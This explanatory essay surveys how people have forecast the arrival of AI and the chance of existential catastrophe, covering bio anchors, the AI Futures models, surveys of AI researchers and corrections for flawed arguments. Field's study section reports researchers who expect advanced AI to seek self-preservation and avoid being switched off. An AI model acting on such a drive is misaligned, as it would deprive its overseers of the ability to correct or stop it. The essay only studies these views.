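A much smaller model with invented numbers shows how separate uncertainties combine. Suppose human-level AI needs 10^16, 10^18, 10^20 or 10^22 operations a second, all equally likely. A project can afford 10^15 operations a second in 2010, and this amount grows tenfold either every 5 years or every 10 years, also equally likely. Each year there is a 1% chance that a catastrophe ends research for good. There is a 90% chance that human-level AI is possible, and if it is, it arrives as soon as a project can afford the hardware.

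The eight combinations of requirement and growth each have a probability of one eighth. The table gives the year the hardware becomes affordable and the chance that research has continued until then.

| Operations per second needed | Year, tenfold every 5 years | Research survives | Year, tenfold every 10 years | Research survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2015 | 95% | 2020 | 90% |
| 10^18 | 2025 | 86% | 2040 | 74% |
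| 10^20 | 2035 | 78% | 2060 | 61% |
| 10^22 | 2045 | 70% | 2080 | 49% |

Five combinations reach their target by 2040, so

P(AI by 2040) = 0.9 × (0.95 + 0.86 + 0.78 + 0.90 + 0.74) ÷ 8 ≈ 48%

Adding the other three gives 68% by 2080. The remaining 32% is a 10% chance that AI is impossible and a 22% chance that a catastrophe comes first. No single path has more than a one-in-eight chance, so a futurist who predicted any one of them would probably be wrong, even if every input were right.

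With eight combinations, the sum is easy to do by hand. When a model has dozens of inputs that can take any value, forecasters usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each input, record the resulting date, and repeat this thousands of times. With 10,000 draws, the estimate for 2040 would normally fall within one percentage point of 48%, but this precision doesn't make the inputs any more reliable.

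The example also shows what happens when the inputs aren't independent. The Uncertain Future's developers listed the assumption of independence first among their model's flaws. A person who is too pessimistic about one technology may be too pessimistic about all of them. Suppose growth is fast whenever the requirement is one of the two lower ones and slow whenever it is one of the two higher ones. The chance of AI by 2030 then rises from 31% to 41%, but the chance by 2045 falls from 56% to 41%, because the remaining combinations don't produce AI until 2060 or 2080. Each input keeps the same probabilities, but both very early and very late dates become more likely.

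### What the application left out

One user of the application posted results in an online discussion thread, *The Uncertain Future*, but didn't fully endorse them. They were 70% for brain-like AI by 2070, about 90% for AI of any kind, and about 48% for a catastrophe that stops research. The user suspected that selecting embryos might make research worse, and that a small nuclear war might speed research up by increasing military spending, but the application couldn't represent either possibility. It also had no question about energy supplies.

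These complaints have the same cause. Users could change every number in the model but not the graph, so the result left out the chance that the graph was wrong. Even someone who answered every question carefully could get an overconfident distribution. The developers hoped to build a platform on which people could add their own parts, but by 2013 a user in the thread pointed out that browsers had effectively stopped running the Java software the model needed.

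The greater limit for estimates of AI risk is that the application forecast when AI would arrive, not whether it would cause harm. The catastrophes it modeled were wars and other disasters that would prevent AI. The developers believed that AI could be catastrophic if it lacked carefully programmed human-friendly goals, but they included no question about how likely that was. Estimating the chance of catastrophe therefore also requires a separate estimate of how likely catastrophe is if human-level AI arrives.

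### Biological anchors

Researchers had begun surveying experts on when AI would arrive, but the next widely read model came from Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. She released *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* in 2020 as a draft for comment. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for general readers, describes transformative AI (TAI) as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

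Moravec and Bostrom had asked when a computer could run a mind as capable as a brain, but Bostrom's calculation left out the cost of training one. Cotra asked when somebody could afford that training. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it over a vast number of examples, which takes far more computation than running it afterwards. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 methods. She then forecast three trends that would make this affordable: cheaper computing, bigger budgets and more efficient algorithms.

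Nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would require, so Cotra took several guesses from biology, the "anchors", and weighted them. The most extreme was the computation done by the brains of all animals over all of evolution. More moderate ones started from the computing power of a human brain and varied the length of the tasks the AI had to learn, from seconds to years. She kept 10% of the weight for the possibility that all the anchors were too low. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports her results as about a 46% chance that the necessary computation would be attainable by 2050 and a personal median of 2050 for transformative AI. In August 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

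By 2026 people could compare Cotra's inputs with what had happened. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used measurements from the research organisation Epoch AI. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computing, but she had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 200%. Her main source was a study in which the computation needed for an image-recognition task had halved every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She adjusted that rate down because she thought progress on transformative AI would probably be slower, but she should have adjusted it up. She had also written that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

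Overall, the model assumed that "effective" computation, which combines the three trends, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but the measured rate was 10.7-fold. At constant growth, closing a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second. Because the growth rate affects the length of the whole wait, an error in it matters more than an error in the requirement. At the measured rate, a requirement ten times higher would add only about one year. This may be why the anchors, which attracted most of the ridicule, did little to make the forecast less accurate. According to Astral Codex Ten, removing all but the most plausible anchors barely changes the result.

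The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two parameters, some of which were rough guesses. He focused on Moore's law and mentioned algorithms only in passing, but his general point was right. Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant, and he thought that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a better one first. No such approach has appeared so far, though AI has advanced faster than Cotra forecast, as Yudkowsky expected.

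Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety organisation Apollo Research, made the most useful criticism, which was that Cotra had entered quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress as single values instead of distributions. As a result, her model gave less than a 10% chance that AI would arrive as early as many forecasters now think most likely. Rayhawk and colleagues had built their application to prevent this mistake by making users enter a range for every belief.

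Nobody can score the 2050 date until transformative AI arrives or 2050 passes. But a forecast based on measurable trends can be checked much sooner, and this one showed a large error within five years. An estimate of the chance of extinction offers fewer early checks.

### Semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, while using hardly any evidence about the technology. His 2021 report for Open Philanthropy treats the years in which researchers have tried and failed to build AGI as a series of unsuccessful trials. It begins with Laplace's rule of succession. If a trial has failed n times and never succeeded, and you knew nothing about its chances beforehand, the probability that the next one succeeds is 1 ÷ (n + 2). The probability of at least one success in the next k trials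 is

k ÷ (n + k + 1)

Researchers founded the field of AI in 1956, so by the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without success. The chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is then 16 ÷ 81, or about 20%.

Davidson found severe problems with this calculation. One is that, with no failures yet, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which nobody who knew anything about AI in 1956 should have believed. Applying the rule to months instead of years raises the chance of success within the first twelve months to 12 ÷ 13, or 92%.

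He therefore replaced the rule with a family of rules in which the forecaster chooses how likely the first trial was to succeed. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, the same 64 failures imply only about a 4% chance by 2036. The priors are "semi-informative" because the forecaster chooses this number using general knowledge, such as how often ambitious research projects succeed, but ignores how close AI seems to be. Davidson's central estimate was about 8% by 2036.

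This is a very pure form of Kahneman's outside view. Its obvious weakness is that every year without AGI counts as a failure, which slightly lowers the estimate for the next year even if AI has just made enormous progress. With the 1-in-300 starting point, the yearly chance would have fallen from 1 in 364 after 2020 to 1 in 369 after 2025. Davidson also counted trials by growth in computing or in the number of researchers, which gives more weight to years when these grew quickly but still ignores what researchers achieved. His result is more useful as a starting point to adjust for evidence than as a forecast.

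In 2023 Davidson built a far more detailed model, extending Cotra's to allow AI to speed up AI research. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, it gave 2030.

### The AI Futures models

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, became known in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might surpass people within a few years. Rayhawk and colleagues had warned against this kind of storyline. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the co-author Eli Lifland acknowledged that a vaguer account is more likely to be true, but said that working through the details produces specific hypotheses, even if each is unlikely. The dates in the story were close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the group began writing.

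The group also builds models that give full probability distributions. A version from December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, has three stages. AI first automates coding, then automates the judgement of which experiments are worth running, and finally improves itself in an intelligence explosion. The first stage ends when AI becomes an "automated coder", meaning that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The main input is the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete with a success rate of about 50%.

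AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised its measurements. Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Both changes happened within roughly three months. The group's next update, later in 2026, moved its forecasts slightly earlier again.

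In that later update the AI Futures Project explained why it no longer relied on time horizons alone. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree about how sharply the trend will accelerate. The group therefore added two other methods. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which it prefers, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so a simple version of the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

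The result depends heavily on the first two numbers, as a few changes to Kokotajlo's inputs show.

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months until automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 |

All of these values are plausible. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The doubling time of 3.5 months comes from surveys of employees at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after an adjustment for one unusually strong model. In those surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. But the first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey, so part of the increase could come from the different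 calculations. The employees also estimated their own productivity, which people often misjudge.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Their agreement deserves less weight than agreement between independent teams, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three and the methods feed into one model with the same assumptions about future computing. The group admitted that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

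The group also compares events with the predictions in its old story, *AI 2027*, and estimates that reality has moved at 70–90% of the story's pace. By its calculation, 75% of the pace would bring the automated coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo thinks 60% would mean early 2028. The comparison does test the forecast, but only loosely, because the percentage depends on which predictions the group includes and how it averages them. Some predictions didn't match events at all. For example, the story had China merging its AI companies' projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this.

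The forecasters adjust the model's results before giving their own forecasts. Lifland's earlier model had a median of December 2028 for a slightly more demanding kind of automated coder. He chose 2030 as his own forecast because he suspected the model had flaws he hadn't found, and he now thinks the later date was better. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought the current model's 70% for an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. He also lowered its figure for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. These adjustments roughly account for the uncertainty about model structure that the 2008 application left out, but the forecasters decide their size by personal judgement.

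Until 2026 the group hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its latest forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the group leaves readers to judge how likely that is. A reader who thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay the automated coder past January 2030 would therefore lower Halstead's 60% to 45%.

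## Surveys of researchers, 2008–2026

Most models of when AI will arrive don't estimate how likely it is to do harm. Researchers have usually estimated that by surveying other researchers. A survey takes less work than a model and draws on many people's judgement instead of one person's, but its result depends on who answers and how the question is worded.

### From conference polls to a survey of four groups

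In 1972, the computer scientist Donald Michie asked 67 British and American specialists about the risk of an eventual machine takeover. According to *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. These answers can't be compared with later ones because terms like "substantial" can't be converted into percentages.

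Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked for probabilities in their informal poll at the Oxford conference of July 2008. The figure usually quoted is a median unconditional probability of 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI before 2100.

Forecasts of when AI would reach human level varied greatly with the audience polled. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41% of 123 participants said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said it would take more than fifty years. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel got very different answers at a 2009 conference for people interested in building AGI. Their 21 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, of passing for a person in conversation (the Turing test) by 2040, and of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. They answered on paper, not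 anonymously, and the response rate is unknown. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom collected anonymous answers from 35 people at another conference, 41% of those they asked. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050.

In 2012 and 2013, the philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to reach beyond a single conference by writing to 549 people in four groups, of whom 170 replied. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, assuming science continued without major disruption. Assuming HLMI would exist at some point, they also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

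| Group | Replies | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI (median year) | Existential catastrophe given HLMI (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

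On average, respondents gave another 13% to "on balance bad". Müller and Bostrom added the two figures and reported a 31% chance that the development of superintelligence would turn out badly, although they had asked respondents to assume only that HLMI would exist.

The groups agreed fairly well about dates but not about harm. People at the conferences, which Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, gave existential catastrophe two to four times the probability that the two more technical groups did, and they supplied 115 of the 170 replies. The overall mean of 18% therefore depends partly on how many people from each group replied. Weighting the groups equally lowers it to 14%, and the mean for the two technical groups alone is about 7%.

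Respondents could tick "never" instead of giving a year, and 28 did so when asked for the year by which the chance of HLMI would reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers from the averages, so the median of 2075 is too early to represent all respondents.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Because it uses a list of authors, the organisers don't have to decide who counts as an expert. They invited authors from two conferences in the first two rounds, and from five conferences and a journal from 2023 on. The table combines figures from AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round.

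| Year of survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% |

In 2016, the question in the last column was about "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction. In later rounds, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to the usual definition of existential catastrophe.

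AI Impacts defines HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Müller and Bostrom's definition only required machines to match a typical person in most professions. The forecast dates are close, 2040 in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2042 in the latest one, but the later respondents were predicting a much larger achievement.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

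The median had doubled in a year, but the mean had hardly moved. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the 2023 mean for the same question as 16.2%. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a median can move from one to the other when very few people change their minds. When AI Impacts pooled the three versions of its 2024 question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents had given at least 10%. If about two dozen of them had said 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%.

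The mean is higher than the median because a minority of respondents give very high probabilities. If ninety people say 5% and ten say 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks, while the mean suits a reader who considers each respondent equally likely to be right and needs a single probability. News reports often quote one or the other without explaining the choice, although in these surveys the two differ by more than the answers changed over eight years of progress in AI.

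### What the wording does

In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was 5% for the general version, 5% for the version that added "within the next 100 years", and 10% for the version about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. The pattern resembles the conjunction fallacy that Tversky and Kahneman found among professional analysts, although each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. The habit of answering in round numbers may also explain some of the gap. Grace replies that the median is at least 5% in every version. That is enough to decide whether the danger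 deserves attention, but not to tell whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

Wording affects dates far more. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. In 2023 the dates for a 50% chance were 2047 and 2116, and in the latest survey they were 2042 and 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later in 2023 and 56 years later in the latest survey. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps only the respondents asked about occupations picture particular jobs that seem hard to automate.

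The organisers can also either fix the probability and ask for the year ("When will there be a 50% chance?") or fix the year and ask for the probability ("What is the chance by 2050?"). Someone with a definite probability for every year who answered 2050 to the first question would answer 50% to the second. Most people have no such probabilities in mind and must invent an answer, which the question itself can influence. A list of years may suggest that those are the reasonable dates to consider, while asking for the year with a 50% chance implies that such a year exists. Müller and Bostrom used only the first style, although they allowed "never" as an answer. AI Impacts assigns each respondent one style at random, fits a smooth curve to that person's answers and then combines the curves. It has kept both styles because its early surveys showed that framing affected the answers.

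AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which one group read examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated the chance of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who weren't prompted this way. A 5% estimate reduced by that much would be about 1 in 20 million.

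Grace doubts that respondents who answered "5%" in her surveys meant something so tiny. A person who believed the chance was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would more naturally write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had all meant minute probabilities. She knows of only one experiment that found the effect, and people who have thought a lot about advanced AI give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. These arguments make it unlikely that respondents hold a much smaller number than they report. They don't rule out that some respondents have no particular number in mind until they read the question, in which case neither answer reflects an estimate they already held.

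A survey's results can look more or less alarming depending on the outcome it asks about. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a study of 272 experts who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But the study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and an event can easily cause losses that large without threatening anyone's survival. By contrast, Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A person can, without contradiction, give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

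### Why medians don't multiply

Beard and colleagues warn against multiplying the median probability that AI arrives by the median probability of catastrophe if it does. The product can be too high or too low, and it is too low for these three imaginary respondents.

| | AI arrives by 2100 | Catastrophe if it arrives | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Ben | 50% | 60% | 30% |
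| Carla | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 50% | 20% | 18% |
| Mean | 50% | 30% | 16.3% |

The first two medians multiply to 10%, but the median probability of catastrophe is 18%. The first median is Ben's answer and the second is Ana's, so multiplying them combines two people's views into an estimate that no respondent holds.

Means do better, though they don't solve the problem. The first two means multiply to 15%, and the mean probability of catastrophe is 16.3%. The exact relation is

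mean of (arrival × harm) = mean arrival × mean harm + covariance

The covariance is positive if people who give a high probability of arrival also tend to give a high probability of harm, and negative if they tend to give a low one. Here it is 1.3 percentage points. A reader can't calculate it from the separate averages and needs each person's pair of answers.

Müller and Bostrom reported a 90% chance of HLMI by 2075 and an 18% chance of existential catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives about 16%, but this figure has no clear meaning because 2075 is the median date respondents gave for a 90% chance, while 18% is a mean probability. The question about harm also had no deadline, so a respondent could have been thinking of a catastrophe in 2200. Müller and Bostrom put the individual answers online, which lets others multiply each person's probabilities before averaging. AI Impacts avoids the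 problem by asking directly for the probability that AI causes extinction or disempowerment, which leaves respondents to combine the probabilities themselves.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't respond, and about 90% didn't in 2024. If those people are less worried than the ones who replied, the published figures are too high.

Some people had their own reasons for not responding. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that their questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To find out what non-respondents thought, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to 28 of them, chosen at random, urging them to answer. Three did. Two of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) earlier than the average for their group, and the third expected it earlier than the group's mean but later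 than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but they acknowledged that the sample was tiny. The three who answered when pressed may also not have been representative of the 25 who still did not.

Grace has answered this objection. Her invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk, so few people could have joined because they were worried about extinction. The team paid respondents and sent reminders to attract people with no special interest. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end. Even if everyone who left or skipped the extinction questions had been among the least worried, the medians would still have been 5%. In 2022 the team varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic effect on the response rate, though Grace says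 this was not a careful experiment.

Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, and only 10.3% of all respondents described the subject as a particular interest. This is Grace's best evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the 5%. It also gives the number less weight as expert opinion, because people who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same median as everyone else. Grace says the answers are rough estimates, useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

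How much non-response matters also depends on which result a reader wants to defend. In the latest survey 51% of those who answered gave at least 10%, and about one person in ten had replied. The proportion among everyone invited would be

0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × (proportion among non-respondents)

The true median would be below 10% if fewer than 49.9% of the non-respondents would have given at least 10%. That requires a difference of only slightly over one percentage point between respondents and non-respondents, which no survey with this response rate can exclude. The conclusion that many AI researchers see a substantial risk would still hold if the difference were much larger.

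The team also compared respondents with non-respondents by sex and education. In 2023, women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average person invited, and the women who took part expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimated risk.

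Other distortions come from the list of people invited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. People who expect little progress in AI presumably tend to choose other careers, so surveys would miss them even if everyone invited responded. The leading AI companies have also been publishing less at academic conferences, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably contains too few researchers from these companies.

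Before a public event at Harvard University, the organisers asked their audience a version of AI Impacts' general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, but the question also differed slightly and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

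A large sample doesn't help if its members make the same mistake. AI researchers read many of the same papers and follow the same news, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If every pair of respondents has errors with a correlation of r, then n respondents are worth as much as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 2,778 respondents of 2023 are worth about 10 independent people, and with a correlation of only 0.01 they are worth about 97. Nobody knows the real correlation, since measuring errors requires knowing the right answer. But opinion does move together. The date for HLMI came one year closer between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years closer in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. The researchers may have been right to react so strongly, but thousands of people reacting to the same event are not thousands of separate pieces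 of evidence about the future.

### Field's study of disagreement

Averages also hide how far apart individual experts are. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it effectively zero. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated the reasons for such differences.

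Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the same fellowship programme as Field. They rated how familiar they were with eight technical terms, four from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI. They then read one of four short texts and rated the statements again.

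The answers formed two clusters. People who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, which Field calls the view of AI as a controllable tool, also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always switch off an AI that behaved badly. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. The beliefs were only correlated, so a respondent could hold some from each cluster. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought those risks were generally overstated.

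If these clusters are real, disagreements about p(doom) may mostly reflect how people picture AI rather than how they judge probabilities. Someone who pictures AI as a better calculator would give a different number from someone who pictures it as a new species, even if both reasoned perfectly.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety tended to be less worried. Field asked respondents how well they knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. About 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field also asked about "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of those who knew that term well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people could always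 turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that much scepticism may come from not knowing the arguments. The data would also fit if worry led people to read about safety, or if a third factor caused both. The sample contained only about ten safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than everyone else, so they may account for much of the pattern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that familiarity with the term accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief.

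The reading exercise tested the explanation more directly, since Field assigned the texts at random. One was a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell about the difficulty of giving machines the right goals, and another was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had any effect, and the different texts produced similar responses. Only 87 people reached the final part. A few minutes' reading does little to make up for a lack of background knowledge, so this result is only modest evidence against Field's explanation.

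Researchers' estimates may also depend on where they work. Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. AI Impacts thinks its surveys reached too few of these company researchers. Including more of them might well raise the surveys' estimates, but it would not show which group is right about AI.

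## Checking the method: flawed arguments and past AI predictions, 2010–2015

An estimate from a model or a survey usually leaves out the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) proposed a formula for including that chance. Their paper, published in a journal in 2010, was about the safety of physics experiments, but the formula applies to any estimate that rests on an argument.

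Suppose a report concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. Its authors have really estimated the chance of disaster if their argument is sound, and a reader also has to allow for the case in which it isn't. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The second product is the risk contributed by argument error, the possibility that the reasoning behind an estimate is wrong. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, and disaster has a 1% chance if it does, the second product is 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The first product is still about one in a billion, so the total is about ten thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. Ord and his co-authors assumed a smaller chance of disaster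 given a mistake, one in a thousand, and got a total of just over one in a million.

Now take an estimate of the size that people give for AI. Someone has an argument that puts the risk at 5%, thinks the argument has a 30% chance of being flawed, and would put the risk at 20% if it were:

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 9.5%

The two cases behave differently when the risk in the case of error changes.

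| Risk if the argument is flawed | Report of 1 in a billion, 0.1% chance of a flaw | Estimate of 5%, 30% chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in a billion | 3.5% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 3.8% |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 5% |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 9.5% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 18.5% |

Almost any probability is higher than one in a billion, so allowing for error nearly always raises the physicists' figure, but it can raise or lower the AI estimate. Ord and colleagues limited their argument to very small probabilities for this reason. They also wrote that a possible flaw in the argument matters little when the reported risk is moderately high, as when 10% becomes 10.001%. That is true only if a flaw is very unlikely. A 30% chance of a flaw doesn't seem excessive for an argument about a technology nobody has built, and here it nearly doubles the estimate.

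The risk if the argument is wrong is the hardest input to estimate. Forecasters can't take it from the argument itself, which they are assuming has failed, and a second argument might be flawed too. In practice they rely on judgement, which for AI means estimating p(doom) without their main reason for having an estimate. The answer also depends on why the argument fails. If it fails because superintelligence is impossible, the remaining risk might be 1%. If it fails because its author overlooked the most likely route to disaster, the remaining risk might be 39%. The 20% in the example could be an average of the two, and a small change in how likely each failure seems would change it a lot.

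The formula makes extreme estimates at both ends harder to defend, because they require a level of trust that few arguments about future technology deserve. Someone might, like Yampolskiy, give a 99% chance of catastrophe, but fall back to 20% if their argument failed. Even if the argument makes catastrophe certain when it is sound, they can allow at most a 1.25% chance that it is flawed. Someone with the same fallback who puts the total risk below 0.1% must put that chance below 0.5%.

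### How often scientific arguments fail

To estimate the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in other fields. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. According to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so even that range is a lower bound on the share of papers that are flawed. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time.

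The paper divides the chance that an argument is sound into three parts: that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model built from it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. If these chances are 95%, 80% and 99%, for example, the argument has about a 75% chance of being sound. Scientists have made mistakes in all three. Lord Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 4–8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

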